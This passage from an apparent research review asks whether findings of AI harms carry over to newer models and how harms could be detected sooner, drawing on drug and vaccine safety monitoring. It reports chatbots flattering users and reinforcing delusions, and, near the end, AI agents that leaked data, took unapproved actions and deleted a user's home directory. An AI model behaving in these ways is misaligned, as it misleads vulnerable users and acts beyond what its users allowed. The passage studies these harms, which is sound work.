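A finding about an old model applies to a new one if the cause of the harm, the product's users and the way they use it have all stayed the same. In several tests on successive models in 2025 and 2026, researchers found that most faults persisted in some form, but their size often changed, and racial bias in hiring changed direction. Researchers therefore have good reason to check a new model for problems found in an old one, but they can't reliably predict from the old study how severe those problems will be.

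### Which findings date fastest

Iacono uses the term *claim currency* for how far a conclusion still holds after the model, or the product around it, has changed. This does not depend on age alone. If GPT-4o answered 68% of a set of questions correctly in September 2024, that will always be true of GPT-4o, but the claim that "language models" answer 68% correctly may be false after the next release. Iacono sorts claims into four kinds.

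| Kind of claim | Example | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|
| Capability or ranking | A model solves a third of the problems in a coding test | Fast, often with the next major release |
| Deployed behaviour | A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | Fast, whenever the product, its rules or the means of access change |
| Error patterns | Models invent the names of software packages | Varies; the pattern may last even if the score changes |
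| Effects on people and institutions | Patients leave out important symptoms when they ask a chatbot for advice | Often slowly, but the model still matters |

The scheme is a proposal. Nobody has yet tested whether different readers would classify the same claim the same way, or whether the ratings predict which findings fail.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, OpenAI reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, which came out 15 months later. The test conditions differed, so the change of model may not account for the whole gain.

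A deployed model's behaviour can change even faster, and without a change of name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) repeated part of a test that another researcher had run in August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch. In August, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers developers as a match for ChatGPT showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed under the same label. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI's update to GPT-5 on 3 October may explain it.

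Error patterns can last for years. In 2024, models often recommended software packages that did not exist, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found that five newer models still did so in April 2026.

The Oxford trial of health advice is an example of the fourth kind. A new model does not change how people describe a headache, but one that asked better questions could make the details they leave out less dangerous, so even this finding depends partly on the model.

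### What has to stay the same

Whether evidence about an old model applies to a new one depends mostly on whether the cause of the harm is still present. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, so a measurement of how much that version flattered people would be of little use for judging its successors. But part of the cause was a reward based on users' ratings, and any later model trained to please its users could develop the same fault. Many studies identify a harmful behaviour without finding its cause, so readers cannot tell from them whether that cause is still present in a new model.

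For the evidence to apply, people also have to use the product in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues held the same kinds of conversation with GPT-4o through ChatGPT and through the API, and found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API. With GPT-5, the app was somewhat worse than the API. A result from the API may therefore not apply to the app, even when the model's name is the same.

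Finally, the finding has to concern the same kind of people who use the new model. A study finding that a chatbot rarely causes dependence in adults is weak evidence about teenagers. The users can also change while the model improves. Suppose a new model halves the risk for every type of user, but the company also opens its app to a group at four times the average risk. That group's risk would still be twice the old average.

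When one of these conditions changes, somebody has to check whether the old finding still applies. The change alone does not refute the finding, and the harm may have become worse.

### Sycophancy

Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 conversations, each 20 turns long, for every combination of model and means of access. Another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and two research assistants graded each reply. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. This agrees in direction with OpenAI's own comparison, in which clinicians preferred GPT-5's answers. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. Fourteen conversations are too few for a precise estimate, and the two graders agreed only moderately.

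Newer versions of Google's Gemini were not always less sycophantic than older ones. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave eight versions of Gemini 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or false agreement, and scored the answers from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5. When the models had no special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Averaged over all the test conditions, the best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. Someone who relied on the tests of Gemini 2.0 would have underestimated sycophancy in Gemini 2.5.

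The recovery is less certain than the decline because the best Gemini 3.0 model was also the main judge of the answers, including its own. Keough checked some scores with another company's model, which was more lenient overall, but this check could not rule out bias in how the Gemini model scored its own answers.

In a wider comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. Older findings that chatbots are sycophantic therefore still hold for newer models, although the amount of sycophancy differs between models.

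However, some harms that people expect from sycophancy may not have persisted, or may never have existed. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 1,500 people to make decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money, with or without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who consulted it made less extreme choices than people who did not, probably because even one-sided advice contained useful information. Of 249 experts asked beforehand, 82% had predicted the opposite. The result shows why testing a model's answers cannot replace studying its users, although short conversations about set problems reveal little about someone who discusses a delusion with a chatbot every night.

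### False statements

An invented package name is a security risk because an attacker can register it and fill the package with malware. Churilov gave five models the same programming requests that Spracklen and colleagues had used on 16 models from 2023 and 2024.

In the earlier study, an average of 5.2% of the package names from commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% from open-source models. In Churilov's study, the rates for the five models ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, so commercial models still made this error at close to the old rate. The one open-weight model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the others. The earlier models made more of these errors in JavaScript than in Python, but all five newer ones made more in Python.

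Even this close repetition may not give rates that are comparable with the earlier ones. Churilov first checked the names against old lists of packages, then rechecked them against the live registries in November 2026, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The 2024 rates might also fall if somebody could recheck them in the same way, so the small improvement among commercial models may not be real. The newer models still pose a danger, because at least 23 of the names they suggested had previously hosted malware.

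Another test suggests that OpenAI has removed much of the cause. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) examines what models do with obscure factual questions they cannot answer correctly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong answer instead of declining in 98% to 99% of such cases, while the small versions of GPT-5 did so in only 3% to 4%. But GPT-5.4-mini, a later small model, still had the highest rate of invented package names in Churilov's test. A model that usually declines to answer obscure questions when it doesn't know the answer may still guess when it writes code.

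Changes to a product can make false statements more common. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over that year, developers made their chatbots answer more questions and gave them web access, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

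By a rough estimate, the first change, fewer refusals, explains about half of the increase. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), quoting NewsGuard, reports that the chatbots declined 31% of questions in 2024 and none in 2025. The 18% of responses that were false in 2024 therefore came from the 69% of questions the chatbots answered, an error rate of 26%. If they had answered every question at that error rate, the total would have risen from 18% to 26%. The rest of the increase could come from web access or from harder questions, since NewsGuard uses false claims that are currently circulating.

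The rate then fell to just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covered 11 chatbots. A different test, of how chatbots answer questions about the news, had already shown an improvement during 2025. The share of answers about the BBC's own news that had a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Across all the broadcasters that took part, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Whether chatbots became more or less reliable in 2025 depends on which questions people ask them.

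### Bias

Bias can change direction as well as size between older and newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested how 14 models screened about 24,000 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names were typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2023 model tested, so the study doesn't show whether other models from that time shared its bias.

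Other tests gave less hopeful results for the newest models. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured stereotypes in the characters that five OpenAI models invented. On most measures, bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found more gender stereotyping in the image generator SDXL than in the older SD 1.5. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) repeated two earlier tests on ten models from 2025 and 2026. Most were biased on at least one test. Earlier research had suggested that the models would consistently favour the same gender, but they did not.

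A model that shows no bias on one task may still be biased on another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no racial or sex bias when recent open-weight models assessed patients' pain, although studies of earlier models had found bias in pain treatment. Other researchers have found bias in the same model families when the models sort emergency patients or assess job applicants. The general warning that models can be biased has therefore held up well, but claims about which group a model favours, and by how much, need a new test for each model and task.

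### Emotional dependence

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users complained that its successors lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave three OpenAI models the same scripted messages from distressed or lonely users. Average empathy scores out of 10 were almost identical, at 8.83 for GPT-5-mini and 8.73 for GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a scenario about panic attacks, it scored two points lower than GPT-4o on avoiding unsafe advice.

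Keeman and Keeman scored the models with their own automated tool and tested them through the API, with a short instruction to be supportive, rather than in ChatGPT. If the scores are roughly right, the quality that attracts lonely people persisted in the new model, while one risk fell and another rose.

A user's attachment can also outlast the model that caused it. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one participant described their emotional dependence on ChatGPT and their shock at losing GPT-4o. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, traces part of the problem to the company's control over a companion's memory, behaviour and availability, which makes attached users dependent on the company's decisions. The company keeps that control when it releases a new model.

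*Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that discussion in Reddit communities for AI companions became more negative and disempowered over time after GPT-5's release, though some users preferred the new model and found it less sycophantic. Interviews and forum posts come mainly from people who are already attached to a chatbot, so they can show that dependence persists when the model changes, but not how often a new model causes it.

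### METR's two trials with programmers

Research on people can be hard to repeat. METR's trials with experienced programmers are an example, though they measure productivity rather than harm.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When allowed AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

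METR's second trial used newer tools and included ten of the original programmers.

| Trial | Programmers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, original programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

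The results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were often missing from the trial. Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, which made it hard to measure how long tasks took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a saving of about 20%, but under assumptions chosen to favour a large saving.

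Within a year, a second trial had cast doubt on the claim that AI slows experienced programmers by 19%. Both the models and the way people worked with them had changed, and the trial cannot show which change mattered more. The finding that programmers misjudged how much AI helped them may hold for longer, since METR still considers programmers' estimates unreliable.

### "That model is obsolete"

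Developers and commentators often respond to a critical study by pointing out that it tested an old model. Axios raises this objection to the Oxford trial and to a study led by a Brown University researcher, which found that chatbots used for therapy may breach ethical standards. The second study tested models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that a new system can invalidate a result within a week of publication.

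Evidence about an old model doesn't apply to a new one when the developer has removed the cause of the problem. Anyone who cited the tests of GPT-3.5 to show that GPT-5.4-mini prefers applicants with white names would be wrong. A study can also become out of date because its criticism led to the fix. Axios notes that companies do train models in response to their critics.

But faults found in an old model can persist in newer ones. Commercial models in 2026 invented package names about as often as those in 2024, and GPT-5 was still sycophantic. Someone would have to give a current model the same conversations to find out whether the Brown study's conclusions still hold. If a newer release were enough to dismiss a study, a company that replaces its main model every two months could dismiss almost any trial with human participants. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the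 only checks on AI development are already inside the companies.

Many organisations still run the old model, so a study of it describes the product they use.

Compensation for past harm depends on evidence about the model used at the time, even if that evidence doesn't apply to newer models. The parents who sued OpenAI over their son's death blame GPT-4o, and a safer successor would not change what GPT-4o told him. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The court will need evidence about the version that rejected them. Testing today's version could mislead the court, because the hiring bias in Gao and colleagues' tests reversed within about a year.

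Evidence about an old model can be lost when the model becomes unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models named in one study were no longer available on 17 August 2026.

### Who should have to show that a fix worked

Iacono proposes that researchers name the successor models released since their tests and, for important claims, rerun a few carefully chosen cases. That is reasonable for a test of a model's answers. But if outsiders had to prove the same harm again after every release, they would have to do so about six times a year for OpenAI alone.

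The developer is better placed to provide the first evidence because it knows what it changed, can run both models before it retires the old one, and can see how people use the product. Comparing the models often takes little work. If the old model failed in 30% of test conversations, about 120 conversations with each model would give an 80% chance of detecting that the new one had halved the rate. If the old model failed in only 1%, the same comparison would take about 4,700 with each.

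A developer also benefits from a good result, so it may choose an easy test. It should rerun the test that revealed the problem, in the product people use, and let outsiders check the results. It would be unfair to demand proof that a fault can never occur, so once a developer has published a convincing comparison, critics who say the harm persists should have to produce new evidence.

The comparison also has to include tests for new faults. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. With the instruction, all eight were less sycophantic but failed more often in conversations where some validation was appropriate. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in those conversations rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have missed these increases and judged the instruction a success.

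For dependence or lost skill, the developer would have to show both that the new model gives better answers in a test and, by following its users over time, that fewer of them come to harm. The follow-up is needed because these harms are changes in the users themselves.

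## How can harms be detected sooner?

People can detect a harm sooner if they start counting cases of it before a product comes out, then compare the product's users with similar people who don't have it yet. US health authorities already do this for new vaccines, using weekly data. This is harder for AI because companies hold the records of use, hospitals and employers hold many of the records of harm, and the models keep changing. Several methods could shorten the delay between a harm appearing and someone detecting it, though none can shorten the latent period before it appears.

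### How long problems with medicines take to emerge

Safety monitoring of medicines is compulsory in the United States, yet problems often take years to emerge. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn, received a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or been the subject of an FDA safety announcement. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. At its recent pace of one main model every 56 days, OpenAI would release about 27 models in that time.

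The 4.2 years cover everything from the side effect's latent period to the FDA's decision. Action can be slow even after evidence exists. The painkiller Vioxx left the US market in 2004, but *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that some researchers argue its heart risk was visible up to four years earlier.

Requiring more safety analyses after release may help detect harms sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved before their makers had confirmed a benefit. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years. This count includes ordinary new warnings on the label, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. For 13 of the drugs, the FDA required follow-up studies that included safety analyses.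 Twelve of those 13 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The extra analyses may have uncovered more problems, or the FDA may have asked for them where it already expected trouble.

### Weekly checks on vaccines

In late 1998, US doctors began giving infants Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus. By July 1999, voluntary reports suggested the vaccine could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction, and later studies found the risk was more than 20 times higher in the two weeks or so after vaccination. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the manufacturer withdrew it. Voluntary reports are a poor way to measure such a risk because many cases go unreported and nobody knows how many people had the vaccine without problems.

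The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with a group of health plans, avoids both problems. It links vaccinations to later diagnoses in the records of more than nine million people (as of 2013). Since 2005 it has checked new vaccines almost in real time, a method called *rapid cycle analysis*. The method has four steps:

1. Before the checks begin, researchers choose a few outcomes to watch, such as seizures, and the days after vaccination in which the vaccine might cause them.
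2. Every week, each health plan counts how many people had the vaccine and how many of them had each outcome, by age and sex. It sends only these totals and keeps the patients' records behind its own firewall.
3. Researchers calculate how many cases they would expect if the vaccine had no effect, using rates from earlier years or from similar people at the same time.
4. They test whether the actual number is higher than chance would explain.

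If researchers test the accumulating data every week at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year rises from 5% to roughly 30%. They therefore need a stricter threshold to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole surveillance period.

The Datalink's standard test, the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, gives each week's data a score. If c is the number of cases so far and e is the expected number, and c is larger than e, the score is:

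c × ln(c/e) − (c − e)

Suppose that researchers expected 4 seizures by now and have counted 11. The score is 11 × ln(11/4) − 7, or about 4.1. If they plan to continue until the expected number reaches 20, the threshold is about 3.6, so they have a signal and start to investigate. Ten seizures would score 3.2, too low for a signal. A one-off test would have given a signal at nine, so testing every week requires two more cases. Some other versions divide the 5% between the tests according to how much of the planned data has arrived by each one, as *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains.

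An earlier version of the test required researchers to guess in advance how much a vaccine might raise a risk. If they set the test to look for a doubling and the true increase was 20%, the data could seem to favour no increase. The newer test estimates the increase from the data.

The system's best-known success was detecting that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. US officials changed their advice as a result. But this was the only one of ten signals over three years that led to a change in national policy. The other nine turned out to have causes such as data errors and changes in how doctors coded diagnoses. The 5% limit covers only false alarms due to chance, not those caused by bad data.

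### What would carry over to AI

A chatbot company could copy most of this routine for harms that appear in its own logs. Before a release, it could choose which kinds of conversation to count, such as those where the model encourages self-harm. It could then use the previous version to estimate how many to expect each week, and apply the same test. A hospital could do the same with software such as the Epic sepsis model.

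Most harms from chatbots are harder to check than harms from vaccines because nobody has records of both who used a chatbot and who was later harmed. A health plan knows who had a vaccine and who later had a seizure, but a chatbot company doesn't know which users later fell ill, and a hospital rarely knows which patients used a chatbot.

A vaccine also stays the same from week to week, while a company may replace a model after two months. If the company restarts the count with each new version, it loses evidence about faults that the versions share. If it continues the old count, the safer record of earlier versions can delay the detection of a dangerous new one. It could keep both counts, but more tests produce more false alarms. With six versions a year and a 5% false-alarm limit for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. A stricter limit would reduce this, but the company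 would have to wait for more cases before acting.

The way a company measures harm can change too. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most repeated tests assume that data used in an earlier test will not change. A company that improves the filter it uses to label conversations would break this assumption unless it relabelled the old conversations and recalculated its tests. Davis and colleagues at the Datalink had a similar problem when they tested their method on old records. Health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years, which made a newer whooping cough vaccine look more dangerous than the one it had replaced. The result reversed when the researchers adjusted for this trend.

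Rapid cycle analysis is least suited to slow-acting harms. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 recent studies that used the method and found none on medicines other than vaccines. Vaccination happens on a known date and its side effects mostly appear soon afterwards, whereas people take many other medicines for months and may develop problems years later. Chatbot use is much more like taking one of those medicines than like getting a vaccine.

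Even the quick version has delays, as some Datalink studies wait 12 weeks for complete records, which is longer than the median time between OpenAI's main models. Early results can also mislead, because the first people to use a product may be at unusually high risk. In its first months, the shingles vaccine Shingrix appeared to increase the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, fivefold, but the increase did not last. A company that released a chatbot first to its most enthusiastic users could get a similar false alarm about dependence.

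### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices are an example of software subject to compulsory safety reporting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 such devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, often more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the FDA's usual route, which doesn't require a trial on patients.

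In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted devices rather than recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, after a median of 458 days. That is much sooner than the 4.2 years for drugs, but still long enough for OpenAI to release eight main models. Devices are probably recalled sooner in part because many of their faults are visible as soon as somebody checks the output. Diagnostic and measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls in the first study.

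Better testing before release might have prevented some of these recalls. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. However, the evidence for a link between these studies and fewer recalls was weak after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices.

Recall records contain little information about faulty updates. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that software caused 46% of 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 9% for other devices. Only seven of the 162 were attributed to a software change, but manufacturers were still investigating another 37. Companies can also often repair a bad update with another update, without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues had to leave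 such repairs out. Developers update chatbots constantly, so counting only recalls would miss most problems with them.

Ren and colleagues also combined US reports of device problems with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with 2.7% of the devices that appeared in neither. Combining sources therefore looks promising, although some notices may have described a fault that had already led to a recall.

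### Releasing a feature to some people first

The table lists six ways to detect or confirm AI harms sooner.

| Method | What it shortens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged release** | The time needed to show that a new feature caused a change | Some people wait for the feature |
| **Standing panel of users** | The time needed to set up a study | Long-term funding, and many people drop out |
| **AI use in health and death records** | The search for a link between a person's harm and AI | Privacy and staff time |
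| **Researchers' access to usage data** | Recruitment and data collection | Privacy, and legal risk for the company |
| **Access to retired models** | Confirmation, when a harm comes to light late | Computing and security |
| **Tests at every release** | The time until someone notices a known fault | Repeated work and false alarms |

Staged release works best when a company chooses at random who gets a feature first. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can then be attributed to the feature. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment of this kind at *The Washington Post*. Before launching AI answers in its search tool, the newspaper tried them on 10,922 readers for up to 38 days, while 26,639 others saw ordinary search results. One worry was that AI answers would narrow the range of news people read. Readers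 who got them saw a wider range of topics if the answers shown on screen are counted as reading, but there was no significant difference in how narrowly individuals read when only the articles they opened are counted.

The experiment ended in November 2024, and the paper came out 22 months later. A company that stages a release gets results quickly, but the public may have to wait much longer for them.

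Companies tend to end these experiments early. In August 2024, the Chinese retailer Alibaba gave an AI agent to 302 customer service workers and withheld it from 345 others, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). After 17 days, it gave the agent to everyone, which left no comparison group. Seventeen days is enough to see whether customers get faster answers, but not whether workers lose skills.

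When a company compares versions of an AI product, how it divides users matters as much as how long it waits for harms to appear. Khanmigo, an AI tutor for schoolchildren, usually assigns versions by conversation, so the same child may use version A on Monday and version B on Tuesday. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) explains that this provides more independent data points. It works well for finding out which version gives better explanations. But if one version made children dependent over several months, the comparison would not show it, because the same children would be in both groups. To detect a cumulative harm, a company has to keep each person on one version.

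Releasing a tool region by region can serve the same purpose without randomisation. The petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool this way, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison for the United States, Britain and Canada. The method subtracts the change in Australia from the change in each of the other countries. It assumes that all four countries would have followed the same trend without the tool, which researchers can check only for the period before the release.

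Only a small share of users would need to stay on the old version of a chatbot for comparison. If a company kept 5% of its chatbot's 10 million users on the old version, that group would have 500,000 people, about twice as many as a study would need in each group to detect a doubling from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000. For a harm that takes six months to develop, they would have to stay on the old version for at least that long, and some would switch to another company's chatbot in the meantime. The comparison would also show only whether the new version is worse than the old one, and both might be harmful.

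### Following the same users over time

A standing panel is a group of users who agree to answer regular surveys. It saves time because the funding, ethics approval and recruitment are already in place when a concern arises. Its members have also described their health and habits before the next release, and a study that starts afterwards cannot reliably reconstruct that information.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show what such a panel can find and how hard it is to maintain. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) responded the second time, and 108 of those had stopped using the app. At that response rate, a team that wants 1,000 people after a year has to recruit about 2,700.

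People who started with heavier use tended to continue it, and those who were still heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Initial use one standard deviation above average was associated, through continued use, with later well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. The second survey measured chatbot use and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have turned to the app rather than become unhappy because of it. With surveys every month or two, researchers could see which came first. A panel of this size could track common problems such as loneliness, but it would contain too few cases of psychosis to compare rates.

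### Recording AI use in health and death records

Danish researchers who wanted to know whether chatbots had harmed psychiatric patients had to search patients' notes for cases where a doctor happened to mention one. If doctors asked every patient a standard question about chatbot use, researchers could compare users with non-users as soon as the data came in. Doctors would need to ask everyone, because if they ask only when they suspect a chatbot is involved, the records will show many harmed users and almost no unharmed ones.

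*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes a simpler step. It would extend Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines, to mental-health harms from AI. This would be quick to set up because the forms and staff already exist. But like the voluntary reports on Rotashield, the reports could suggest that a harm exists without showing how common it is.

Coroners could record whether the person who died had been using a chatbot and which one, but the evidence may be difficult to get. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in Britain, technology companies took years to give a coroner data about her last months online, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*. A deadline for answering such requests would probably save more time than adding a chatbot question to the coroner's form.

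Consumer Reports also describes a proposal by Orben and Matias for a public register of harms that would be "bad if true". People would report problems, and researchers would move each suspected harm up or down the register as evidence arrived. Being listed would not confirm that a harm was real, but the register could help scientists choose what to study before a scandal breaks.

*Alignment Plausibility* (2026) notes that few organisations systematically track psychological outcomes after an AI system's release, beyond acute risks such as suicide. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers monitor changes in a model's behaviour while hospitals and other adopters monitor effects on patients, much as hospitals routinely check their scanners. It warns that organisations may struggle to share the data.

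Registers also need steady funding and political support. The Independent's *Nearly half of CDC surveillance databases have stopped updating* reports that 38 of the 82 databases the CDC normally updated every month had unexplained pauses in 2025. Nearly 90% of the paused databases covered vaccination. Researchers who rely on a register could easily mistake such a gap for a lack of harm.

### Opening up the data that companies keep

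Outside researchers could study how people already use a chatbot, without recruiting volunteers, if they had access to usage records. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving them controlled access to records from products in use. It reviews generative AI research by five companies and six US universities from 2020 to early 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion or misinformation.

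Companies have reasons to refuse researchers access to their records. Conversations are private, and a researcher might find something that helps a plaintiff in court. Strauss and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that open their records, but this might make it harder for injured users to get compensation.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink's coordinating centre protects privacy by sending a program to each health plan, which runs it on its own records and returns only what the study needs. A chatbot company could likewise run an outside team's program on its conversations and return weekly totals. Somebody independent would need to check that the company had run the program on all the relevant conversations. To learn whether users later came to harm, the team would also need their consent to link the conversations to their health records.

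### Keeping old models and repeating old tests

Access to a retired model can shorten the time it takes to confirm a harm, though it does not help anyone notice one. When a complaint arrives two years after a conversation, an investigator could give the same model the same messages and see whether it repeats the behaviour. Without the model, the investigator has only the transcript, if that survives. For this test, the developer would also have to keep the product's instructions and filters.

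The developer could withdraw a dangerous model from the public but store it and run it for approved researchers and courts on request, which would cost much less than serving millions of people. The developer would still have to protect the stored copy from theft and maintain software that can run it.

Repeating tests at every release can catch a known fault before anyone is exposed to the new model. The developer should compare each model with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor. Suppose a test can reliably detect a rise of five percentage points in harmful answers, and each of six successive models is three points worse than the last. Each comparison with the previous model would probably miss the change, but the sixth model would be 18 points worse than the original.

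Running more tests also produces more false alarms. A developer that runs 100 tests on each release, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms per release even if nothing has become worse. It can rerun the failed tests with new prompts to see which failures recur, and this adds days rather than months. These tests still miss harms that build up gradually in users and faults that nobody has thought to test for.

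### Searching public complaints

People often describe a new problem online before researchers think to look for it. Rowe and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, built their Reddit system to find such complaints. A language model filtered 5.7 million posts from 18 months down to the 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. It then summarised these posts and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories that it had drawn up from the posts.

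The system detected three trends. Posts about AI agents that leaked data or took unapproved actions rose steeply in early 2026, as such agents spread. In one post, a user described returning to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. A steadily growing share of posts complained about exaggerated claims for AI, many of them from people whose managers had introduced it too early. Posts grieving the loss of AI companions peaked in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

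Rowe and colleagues checked the filter on 100 posts, 50 that it had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the posts it accepted, 70% described an AI harm (its *precision*), and it accepted 97% of the posts that described one (its *recall*).

The recall figure is probably too high for the full collection, because the filter rejected far more posts than it accepted. The figure implies that only one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was a real complaint. If the filter was wrong about one in 50 of up to 5.1 million rejected posts, it missed about 100,000 real complaints and found about 400,000, a recall of roughly 0.80. One error in 50 is also too few for a precise estimate, and the true recall could be below 0.50 or close to 1.

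The choice of forums may exaggerate the growth in complaints. Rowe and colleagues studied posts from January 2025 to June 2026, but they chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026. Forums where people complained a lot in early 2025 and then lost interest were less likely to be included. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The system can't collect reports from people who never post, including those who don't know that an AI system has harmed them.

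Rowe and colleagues say that their approach cuts detection from months to days. The effects of OpenAI's changes showed up in the posts within days, but the researchers analysed the posts later, when they already knew what had happened. News reports had also covered the loss of GPT-4o at the time. A fairer test would run the system every week on new posts, with expected numbers and alarm thresholds fixed in advance, and count how many alarms revealed a harm that nobody had yet recognised.

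## Should deployment wait for evidence of safety?

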